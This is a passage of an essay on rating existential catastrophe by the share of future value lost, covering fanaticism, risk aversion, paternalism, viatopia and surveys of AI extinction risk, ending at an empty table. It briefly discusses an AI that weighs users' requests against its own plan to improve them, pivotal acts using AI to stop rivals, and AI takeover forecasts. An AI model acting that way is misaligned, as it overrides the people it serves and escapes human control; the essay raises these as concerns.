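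Wilkinson answers the charge that fanaticism is absurd by arguing that people judge small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a fair reason to distrust intuitions about chances of one in 10 billion, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the resistance to a 60–40 gamble with extinction.

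### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a version of this, partly because each of us lives only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of independent gambles, but a single life is too short for a one in a billion gamble to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson answers that this matters less in ethics, because so many people make moral choices that if all of them maximise expected value, some of their unlikely gambles will succeed.

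That answer is weak for gambles with extinction, because a civilisation that loses once cannot gamble again. The gains could average out only across many civilisations, each making its own gamble. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but gains elsewhere would not help a civilisation that had destroyed itself.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that we can't simply ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Any outcome divides into more specific ones, such as slightly different ways for ten happy years to go, and if we describe them finely enough, each falls below the threshold. They suggest ignoring the extreme tails of a distribution instead, except to break ties. A chance just below the threshold then gets almost no weight, so a chance of creating 10^80 lives can be no better than a minutely larger chance of creating one. A chance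 just above it can still outweigh any certainty. With a threshold of 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a good enough future would beat a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is hardly less fanatical than accepting Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble.

### Limiting how good a future can be

An upper limit on value is a more natural way to avoid recommending extreme gambles. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 because it is already close to the limit, only a gamble with more than an 80% chance of the best feasible future can beat it. The limit doesn't change the choice between a 10% and a 20% risk, because 0.10 and 0.12 are already amounts of value, whatever theory they come from.

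Beckstead and Thomas argue that upper limits on value lead to strange forms of caution. Suppose a coin toss will give someone either 10^10 years of happy life or an hour of misery. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, we shouldn't add one second to the hour of misery to lengthen the happy life to 10^80 years. A limit can also still favor some long shots. In a utopia whose history seems to have been almost as good as its present, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing to a total near the limit. An act that would help a few people only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true could be better, because the total would then be far from the limit.

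If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, tiny chances of terrible futures again become decisive. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that, with 10^22 star systems available, the worst feasible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Anyone who gave that future more than a 1 in 10^22 chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation.

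Being unsure whether value has a limit may not prevent recklessness either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who apply expected utility theory to their uncertainty about moral theories must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. Suppose someone is unsure whether the best use of resources is ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand times better than ordinary uses. If their confidence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme theories dominate, and the expected value of the best use may be undefined. Giving every theory its own scale from extinction to the best future would prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that normalisation.

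### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Risk aversion affects more ordinary choices. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a function r transforms the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so that bad outcomes can get extra weight. If extinction is worth 0, a future worth v with probability p is worth r(p) × v. With r(p) = p², the option with a 10% risk is worth 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081, and the option with a 20% risk is worth 0.64 × 0.12 = 0.077. The safer option now wins. (On this theory, the values can't come from Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble method, which requires the independence condition that the theory rejects.)

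Weighting by r(p) doesn't prevent fanaticism, because r(p) × v can still grow without limit if v can. The table compares the rules on four choices, with the value of common-sense utopia set at 10^-22.

| Gamble and alternative | Expected value | Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Square the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk with Flourishing 0.12, or 10% risk with 0.10 | Gamble | Gamble | Safe option |
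| 60–40 gamble on eutopia, or a guaranteed future worth 0.5 | Gamble | Gamble | Safe option |
| 0.001% chance of a near-best future, or common-sense utopia | Gamble | Safe option | Gamble |
| One in 10 billion chance of the best future, or an ideal Milky Way | Gamble | Safe option | Safe option |

A defender who wants to refuse all four gambles therefore needs more caution than either rule provides.

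Risk aversion can also favor extinction over survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth −1. The expected value of survival is 0.2, so survival is better. If we are risk-averse and square the probability of the good outcome, survival is worth −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28, so extinction is better. With this weighting, extinction is better whenever the chance of the miserable future is above about 29%, compared with 50% under expected value.

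In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. He also argues that such a rule can favour hastening extinction with the same probabilities and utilities that make expected utility theory favour delaying it. He expects many readers to take this as a refutation of the consequentialism or the theory of value behind the argument, but remains agnostic. Whether a risk-averse rule protects humanity therefore depends on whether extinction is the worst possible outcome. Extinction is the worst outcome in the table, which is why squaring the probabilities looks prudent there.

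### Protecting people alive now

Another reply accepts that gambling on a civilisation twice as good could have the better expected result, but denies that anyone, including a company or government, may risk killing everyone to get it. The 800 million expected deaths in the opening example would be among people alive now, who have not agreed to the risk, while most of the benefits would go to people who don't yet exist.

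A constraint of this kind needs a limit, because driving a car also imposes a small risk of death on strangers. If the limit were one extra chance in a thousand of killing everyone, it would rule out all the gambles above. But no formula for the value of the future supplies the limit, and the answer may depend on consent, on the alternatives and on whether those at risk also stand to benefit. A ban on imposing risks also has less to say about failing to remove them. A government that declines to fund protection against pandemics in order to improve institutions leaves people in danger without creating the danger itself. (Whether it may coerce people for the sake of a better future is a separate question.)

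Defenders could go further and use the measure only to describe prospects, not to recommend actions. The riskier option would still count as the better prospect, because that follows from the gamble method and the figures 0.090 and 0.096. Someone who objects only to imposing the risk can accept this ranking and still refuse to gamble, but anyone who thinks the riskier option is worse has to reject the method or the figures.

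### Whether counting extinction is safer

A rule of minimising the probability of extinction would never recommend a higher risk of extinction for the sake of a better future, which is an advantage over minimising the share lost. But it would recommend giving up any amount of freedom or happiness for the slightest reduction in risk. The same problem affects Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which tells people acting for the impartial good to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Maxipok recommends the world government, whereas minimising the share lost means accepting the 1% risk, because 99% of the original value is more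 than 95%.

Even this case supports the measure less than it seems to. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and many people would give up 5% of the value of the distant future to prevent them. The two rules would agree if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is unlikely, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space.

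Extinction-based reasoning is just as vulnerable to the fanaticism objection once it counts the value of future lives. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the probability of extinction by one in 100 million is better than saving a million people today for certain. A forum summary of Wilkinson's paper reports that Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions. The objection is weaker against someone who counts only the eight billion people alive now, because the same reduction would then save 80 lives in expectation, and saving the million people would be better.

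## Whether aiming at near-best futures invites paternalism

A civilisation can lose most of its achievable value without taking any gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill look for mistakes that could ruin the future "even in a world which everyone approves of". In one of their examples, people engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they feel highly satisfied with circumstances far worse than they could have had. In another, a broadly liberal society bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or a threat to public order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Either society could lose over 90% of future value without anyone feeling that something is missing.

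Critics can object that aiming at near-best futures invites paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. If happy and free people can be badly wrong about their own society, those who think they know better may feel entitled to take charge.

### From contentment to control

The argument has five steps:

1. A free and contented society can lose most of the value it could have had.
2. Its members' approval therefore doesn't show that it is good.
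3. Somebody with better moral judgement could know what they are missing.
4. The loss is so large that preventing it matters more than respecting their choices.
5. That person therefore has a strong reason to overrule them.

Step 2 follows from step 1, and people who have never heard of the measure accept something like step 2. Anyone who thinks a government could drug its citizens into contentment believes that contentment can mislead. But step 2 is easy to exaggerate. Approval is weak evidence when somebody has engineered it, but it is good evidence, though not proof, when people can argue, protest and leave.

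Moorhouse and MacAskill don't assert the other three steps. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He also holds that some ways of promoting the good are impermissible. In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that people with the correct moral view might get their way by force, but they set this possibility aside because they see no reason why such people would be more likely than anyone else to win. That is a good reason not to expect much from force in general, but it wouldn't restrain somebody who was confident of winning.

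The argument also treats very different losses alike. Suppose a contented society owns digital minds and gives them poor lives. Freeing them would protect victims from their owners, which most liberals would support. If people have instead engineered themselves to enjoy an empty life, interfering for their own good would be paternalism in the strict sense. Now suppose a happy society settles one galaxy and leaves billions of others unused. Its members could already be as well off as possible, so forcing them to expand wouldn't help them. Yet if value is proportional to resources, this society loses more than 99.99% of the possible value. The largest percentage losses can therefore occur in cases where coercion is hardest to justify.

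### Older objections to ideal societies

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised "utopian engineering", which starts from a blueprint for the whole of society. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", which tries to remedy the worst existing evils one at a time. He thought carrying out a blueprint would require strong rule by a few people. Those rulers would have to suppress opposition, and would then stop hearing the complaints from which they could learn that their plan was failing. He also saw no rational method for settling disputes about ultimate ideals, so he expected people with rival blueprints to end up using force.

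Measuring the share of future value lost doesn't require a blueprint, because the benchmark is a point on a ranking and nobody has to describe the future at that point. Popper's point about complaints still applies, because an official who has learned that approval doesn't show a policy is good may easily conclude that disapproval doesn't show it is bad. Cosmos Institute adds that people normally settle what is worth wanting by arguing for their views, hearing objections and sometimes giving those views up. In its view, an answer has standing because it has survived this process, which a theorist's formula has not been through.

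Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, described a different route to coercion in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). People sometimes distinguish a person's everyday self, with its actual wishes, from a "real" self that wants only what is rational. Rulers who claim to speak for the real self can then coerce people against their actual wishes and call it liberation. Berlin also believed that genuine values conflict, so no society could fully realise all of them. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he warned that people who believe a final solution is possible will think no sacrifice too great for it. Measuring catastrophe by the share of future value lost can encourage that thought. If an ideal Milky Way society achieves one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, then almost anything that happens to the present generation looks negligible compared with a slightly better chance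 of the best future.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubted that we need an ideal. He argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest, and can judge one arrangement more just than another without describing a perfectly just society. Knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough to rank two arrangements either, because they can fall short of it in different respects. Sen's point fits the formula well, since doubling the value of the benchmark halves every option's score without changing their order. Someone choosing between two policies could therefore leave the benchmark out, but would still need to know how good each policy's results would be.

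The political philosopher Gerald Gaus thought Sen's approach works only if a series of improvements leads to the best society. It may not, just as a climber in fog who always walks uphill may get stuck on a low hill when reaching the highest peak requires going down first. An ideal would then help us choose a direction. But in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus argued that we know least about the societies most unlike our own. People who pursue a distant ideal therefore ask everyone to give up fairly certain improvements nearby for a society that nobody understands well.

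Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model has no such low hills, because it multiplies several factors together and raising any of them raises the product. For the same increase, the lowest factor offers the largest gain. Moving a factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the value of the future, whereas moving one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 12.5%. Popper's advice to deal with the worst evil first would work perfectly if people could tell which factor was low. They need help noticing flaws, and free criticism seems more likely to provide it than rule by people who are sure they have already found them.

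### Warnings from within the field

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay on the perils of maximisation that pushing one goal as far as possible is dangerous when people are unsure what the goal is and can't measure it, because they will sacrifice whatever they have left out. He thought most effective altruists avoid this danger because they are moderate and have mixed values.

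The toy model can show how this might happen. Suppose all five factors are 0.6, so the future's value is their product, 0.078. A planner who recognises only four of them calculates 0.13. The planner raises those four to 0.9, but doing so lowers the fifth, perhaps autonomy, to 0.05. The planner's estimate rises fivefold to 0.66, while the true value falls to 0.033, less than half of what it was.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were more concerned with who makes such judgements. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk relied heavily on a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They pointed out that few people share this outlook, although decisions based on it could affect everyone. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from views about which future would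 be ideal, and wanted risks to be judged more democratically.

A single figure for the share lost makes that separation harder. In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of not surviving accounts for only 20 of the 92 percentage points lost. The other 72 depend on how far he thinks futures in which we survive fall short, and he has no more authority to settle that than anyone else. Publishing the two parts separately would at least let readers accept the survival estimate and reject his judgment of the futures that follow.

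The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) examines the wish for control. A familiar argument holds that value is fragile, so an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith notes that this argument may also apply to people. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then other humans and later generations are also threats, and someone who takes this seriously could want power over all of them. Carlsmith doesn't recommend seeking that power, and he defends tolerance, respect for boundaries and cooperation with those whose values differ from ours.

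His point bears directly on fussy theories of value, which imply that few likely futures come close to the best. Someone who accepts such a theory may fear that the future will be wasted unless people with exactly the right values control it. That fear makes steps 3 and 4 look much less far-fetched.

### How the measure scores authoritarian rule

Defenders can reply that the measure includes the harm done by authoritarian control. In the Strong World Government case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, living with a 1% risk of extinction scores 0.99, while a government that removes the risk but loses 5% of future value scores 0.95, so the government is the worse option by this measure.

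However, this defence depends on the numbers, because the measure supports the government whenever the risk it removes exceeds the share of value it loses. With a 10% risk of extinction, refusing the government scores 0.90 and accepting it still scores 0.95, so permanent authoritarian control now scores higher. Risks of that size are not unusual in this debate, since Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The 5% loss is also an assumption, and it could be far larger under permanent rule if Popper was right that authoritarian rulers lose the ability to correct their mistakes.

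A benevolent ruler is a harder case, because somebody might expect such a ruler to improve the future. Suppose a ruler with the right values would bring about a future worth 0.5, and one with the wrong values a future worth 0.02. The table shows how likely the ruler must be to have the right values before handing over power scores better on the measure. The last column assumes that having the right values means answering five independent moral questions correctly.

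| Expected value of an open society | Chance of the right values needed | Chance needed on each of five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 79% | 95% |

MacAskill estimates that surviving humanity will achieve 5–10% of the best feasible value. On that estimate, the measure can favour a takeover without anyone being certain about values, because a one in six chance that the ruler is right is enough. This result is mainly due to the estimate's pessimism about the open society.

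Moorhouse and MacAskill expect free societies to fall short partly because there are many hard moral questions, but a would-be ruler faces the same questions. A ruler with an even chance of getting each of the five right has a one in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting them all right, and at those odds the open society does better in every row. Bad rulers could also be much worse than the table assumes. If a ruler with the wrong values would produce a future worth −0.5, the required chance in the second row rises from 17% to 60%.

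The measure usually counts against a takeover by someone who is honest about how hard the questions are. It offers little protection against overconfident people, who will put their own chance of reaching a near-best future much higher, and people who want to rule the world are unlikely to be modest about their own values.

Besides preventing bad rule, spreading power widely may lead to more spending on shared moral goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers causes that many people want to succeed for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of a thousand people has one unit of resources. Each gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending it on themselves, but only 0.01 from every unit that anyone spends on the cause. Acting alone, they all spend on themselves. If they agree to fund the cause together, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units instead of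 1. A dictator with the same preferences and all thousand units would get 1,000 from spending everything selfishly and only 10 from spending it all on the cause, so the cause would get nothing.

The example assumes that people care about the same cause and that a dictator never tires of luxuries, and Forethought's conclusion about spreading power is tentative. But the example shows how a society of fairly selfish people could do better than a fairly selfish ruler, without overruling anyone. Trade between people with different values works similarly, and Forethought considers trade and compromise the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow.

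### What rival states could agree on

Even people with good intentions may find it hard to pursue a better future together. In January 2026, a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, replied that avoiding existential catastrophe is easier to coordinate around because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on anything that locked in particular values, or even a particular way of making decisions. The reader worried that moving away from Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb about avoiding such catastrophes, would lead towards "pivotal acts".

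A pivotal act is a drastic step by which a single group changes the course of history, such as an AI company using its system to stop every rival from building one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that this would alarm even the head of the company, because the plan would need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and such employees might one day turn an AI on their employer because of "their own notion of the greater good".

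Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested that participants in a March 2025 online debate might ask whether any way of increasing the future's value has as much moral support as reducing the risk of extinction. Promoting any detailed picture of the ideal society surely doesn't, because states that can't agree on religion or property would have no chance of agreeing on the correct theory of wellbeing.

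But some proposals for improving the future would only require states to refrain from doing something. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless states renewed them. A government that fears its rivals has a selfish reason to accept limits that also bind those rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which froze territorial claims without deciding whose were valid.

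Agreeing to avoid extinction also doesn't settle how to do it. Another reader of Forethought's summary pointed out that people who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or press on to stay ahead of less careful developers. In the Strong World Government case, governments that cared only about survival would have to accept a permanent change in how people live. The first reader's objection is therefore strong against imposing an ideal, but weaker against agreements that leave the choice of ideal open.

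### Viatopia and its critics

MacAskill himself proposes leaving that choice open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" to mean a halfway stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows a good education will keep options open. He rejects utopianism because every generation has been confident about the perfect society and its descendants have found the errors obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to later generations too.

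MacAskill also thinks Popper's piecemeal approach won't be enough once AI far exceeds human abilities, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need some way to rank them. They may have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions. To guide such choices, he borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, as well as conditions that would help a society improve its aims, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

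This answers the charge that he wants to impose a particular ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society could be too vigilant about moral error. It could become so overbearing, meddling or paranoid that its efforts did great harm or stifled the freedom and openness that moral progress needs. A world run by moral guardians would therefore be one of the failures their measure is meant to detect.

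Viatopia isn't neutral, though. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, notes that openness and flexibility are controversial values, and that later generations may regret the open society he advocates. The review still considers openness the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. Someone who believes their faith already has the truth could reasonably think a society that keeps every question open has gone wrong, so they would have to accept more than a procedure to accept viatopia.

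Keeping options open may also require stopping people who want to close them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that if some values are bound to become permanent, they should at least be open-minded ones, but that it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in. Everyone would then know that nobody could win by being the first to lock in their values. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, cites this passage as an example of what it calls social and even political obtuseness, which it traces to a neglect of conscience. The passage does leave out a political difficulty. People will believe that nobody can lock in their values only if somebody has the power to stop those who try, and whoever has that power may be able to lock in their own values.

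A reader of Forethought's newsletter unintentionally illustrated the risk of paternalism. The reader proposed blocking the decisions most likely to be irreversible, such as launching self-replicating probes to settle other star systems, and added that it might be possible to build the blocking mechanisms unilaterally. The proposal is meant to preserve everyone's choices, but a group that acted unilaterally would be deciding for everyone else which choices to rule out.

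Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection could be used to secure a longer one, and so on. The idea comes from a more worrying process, in which a short hold on power is used to extend itself. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive in that time and make the regime permanent. The same institution could start either process, because a body with enough authority to protect ten years of reflection could spend those years making itself impossible to remove. In his own list, MacAskill asks for structures that nobody can easily overturn.

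Charbel Raphael likes the idea of viatopia but doubts that it can succeed alone. He would combine it with local experiments in different ways of living and a budget for solving the most pressing problems one by one. He thinks shared values usually come from history, not design, though he cites the United Nations Charter as a case where states aligned without becoming uniform. The local experiments have an advantage that Popper would have recognised, since a failed one does limited damage and others can learn from it.

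### Power, confidence and the measure

Paternalism depends more on confidence in one's own values and the power to impose them than on the measure. Rulers persecuted heretics for the good of their souls long before anyone calculated shares of future value. Someone who uses the measure but has little confidence in any set of values will usually find that the open society scores better, as in the table of rulers. And readers can ignore a philosopher who is certain that everyone else is wrong but can only publish books.

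The main danger is concentrated power, because it lets one group's mistakes bind everyone else. Confidence about values gives a group the motive to seek that power. The measure contributes too, though less, because the less value free people are expected to achieve, the less confident a would-be ruler needs to be to justify taking power. Anyone who uses the measure to guide decisions should also accept separate limits on coercion, because authoritarian rule could score better under different estimates.

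*Beyond Existential Risk* doesn't fully resolve the worry about paternalism. It recommends distributing power so that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI, and ensuring that responsible, humble and morally motivated people design any institutions that become permanent. These aims conflict if the public would choose somebody else. People who think they are humble enough to design such institutions may also be wrong about that.

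Milder forms of the conflict already arise in the design of AI systems. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discussed whether AI systems should nudge their users towards better behaviour. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said many people get "the creeps" from the thought of an AI that weighs their request against its plan to improve them. MacAskill favours broad and uncontroversial social aims, and nudges that users would endorse on reflection, such as help thinking through an ethical dilemma. He does not want AI systems to promote a particular moral theory.

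Berlin's warning applies to the phrase "on reflection" because the phrase appeals to what a wiser version of the user would want. The danger is small as long as users can see the nudge, refuse it and choose an adviser with a different outlook. It grows if everyone relies on similar advisers, and MacAskill himself observes that a handful of companies, and a few people within them, currently decide how AI systems behave.

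## Whether the public and policymakers can use the measure

A government that set out to reduce the share of future value lost would probably struggle to explain this goal to voters. Nobody can check an estimate of lost value, so an official could defend almost any figure. Few people outside a small circle of philosophers and AI researchers understand the measure, or would accept its assumptions if they did. Extinction seems easier to check and to understand, because everyone knows what it means for everyone to die.

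### What would settle a forecast

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a similar warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the discussion that followed reached many non-experts. They knew what Hubinger's number referred to, whether or not they agreed with it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the outcome as "the last human drawing the last breath".

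Hubinger's forecast also has a deadline, but humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against it. A 10% risk implies a 90% chance of survival, and a 1% risk implies a 99% chance, so if people are still alive in 2036, that favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. If they aren't, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same article that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

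Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by asking about smaller disasters. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that in late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Most people would survive such a catastrophe and could say whether it had happened.

A forecast that humanity will lose 70% of future value is much harder to settle. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the future will be worth 30% of the best feasible future, and people in 2100 want to know whether she was right. They can find out who holds power, how long people live and whether digital minds have rights, but they can't observe the best feasible future, because it didn't happen, and most of their own future still lies ahead. Even with a complete history of the universe, they would need to choose a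 theory of value before they could score it.

People can still check part of the estimate against events. If the forecaster gives probabilities for an AI takeover, a world dictatorship and many similar events by 2060, they can later see how accurate she was. But they can't learn from events how bad a world dictatorship is. Anyone who publishes an estimate of lost value should therefore keep the probabilities separate from the values, so readers know which part evidence could correct.

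Forecasters could also predict what share of value a panel of experts in 2060 will consider lost, and the panel's answer would settle the forecast. However, the forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinions, which depend on its members' moral theories.

Readers can also easily mistake such predictions for ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would say AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. In November 2025, a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had reported this as a probability without asking the experts for one, and the institute changed its wording. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow could still have predicted that 23% of the panel would call it rapid.

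### How AI risk researchers read "drastically"

The closest thing to a survey about lost value is from May 2021. Its organiser sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question was how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The second was the same, except that the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

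The survey answers are probabilities that a large share of value will be lost, not estimates of the share itself, and the survey didn't define "drastically". One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the word confusing. It could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been much better still, or one in which we destroy the world. This respondent tried to give an answer between the two readings.

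In the online discussion, the reader who wanted the survey to ask what fraction of value would be lost suggested that it could state a threshold instead. The organiser had meant a large relative loss, and thought losing 10% of humanity's potential would count as an existential catastrophe. Another participant pointed out that Ord uses the term only when very little of that potential remains, which suggests a loss closer to 90%. The organiser replied that the threshold hardly matters if failures with advanced AI almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value. That is a fair defence for respondents who share this expectation, but many might not.

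The survey's benchmark was also different from Moorhouse and MacAskill's. Respondents were asked in a note to compare the future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on AI safety, for example by having ten thousand of the best researchers work on it for 200 years. Suppose that, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, our future is worth 0.08 and that world's future is worth 0.10. We would have lost 20% of the value measured against the survey's benchmark, and 92% measured against the best feasible future. The organiser would count the 20% loss as drastic, but Ord would not.

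Other respondents explained how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One put the risk from AI systems not doing what people intended at 56%, but would have said 38% if they had taken the wording literally. Another answered 50% and thought a narrower reading might lower that to 15%.

A separate survey asked AI risk researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, whatever the cause. Its answers should have been higher than the other survey's because the question covered more possibilities, but the median was 10% and the mean 23%. The people who ran it thought some respondents might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite a note explaining the difference. If specialists misread these terms, voters probably will too. Stating a threshold would remove some of the confusion, but it wouldn't make the answers easier to check.

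### Extinction, disempowerment and a range of outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much wider set of AI researchers about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

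AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The figures here are from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

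This wording includes a takeover that leaves people alive, and respondents can answer without putting a value on the whole future. But "severe", like "drastically", is open to interpretation. Christiano, for instance, thought a world run by AI systems would not necessarily be terrible. Respondents may disagree about whether a comfortable life under such systems counts as severe disempowerment.

AI Impacts has also asked survey respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These answers can't be converted into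 a share of value lost, because respondents don't say how much better a good outcome is than a neutral one.

The two kinds of question also give results that are hard to reconcile. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 survey as finding that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, but only 38% gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes. We would expect the 38% to be the higher figure, because "extremely bad" should cover both extinction and severe disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable machines exist. People may assign a lower probability to a disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

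Wording had an even larger effect on researchers' latest forecasts of when AI will reach human level. They gave 2042 as the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. So asking about familiar events doesn't guarantee stable answers.

Some researchers object to the survey as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions reflected the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey is because they misunderstand its methods.

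Even if the methods are sound, the answers vary widely. A quarter of respondents in the latest survey put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania asks in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* what a non-expert should do with such numbers. One of his readers answered that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since either is far too high. That is a good reply, and it points to a practical advantage of extinction forecasts. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree on what they want to prevent, whereas people who expect to lose the same share of the future's value may want opposite policies.

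### What people think extinction would take away

Whether voters would accept the measure depends partly on whether they see extinction as the loss of a future or just as a very large number of deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a version of Parfit's thought experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers classed those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

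The researchers ran five versions. The basic one gave no further information. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future. The last described a very good future, in which humanity recovers from any catastrophe it survives and lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

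The table shows the percentage in each sample who found extinction uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
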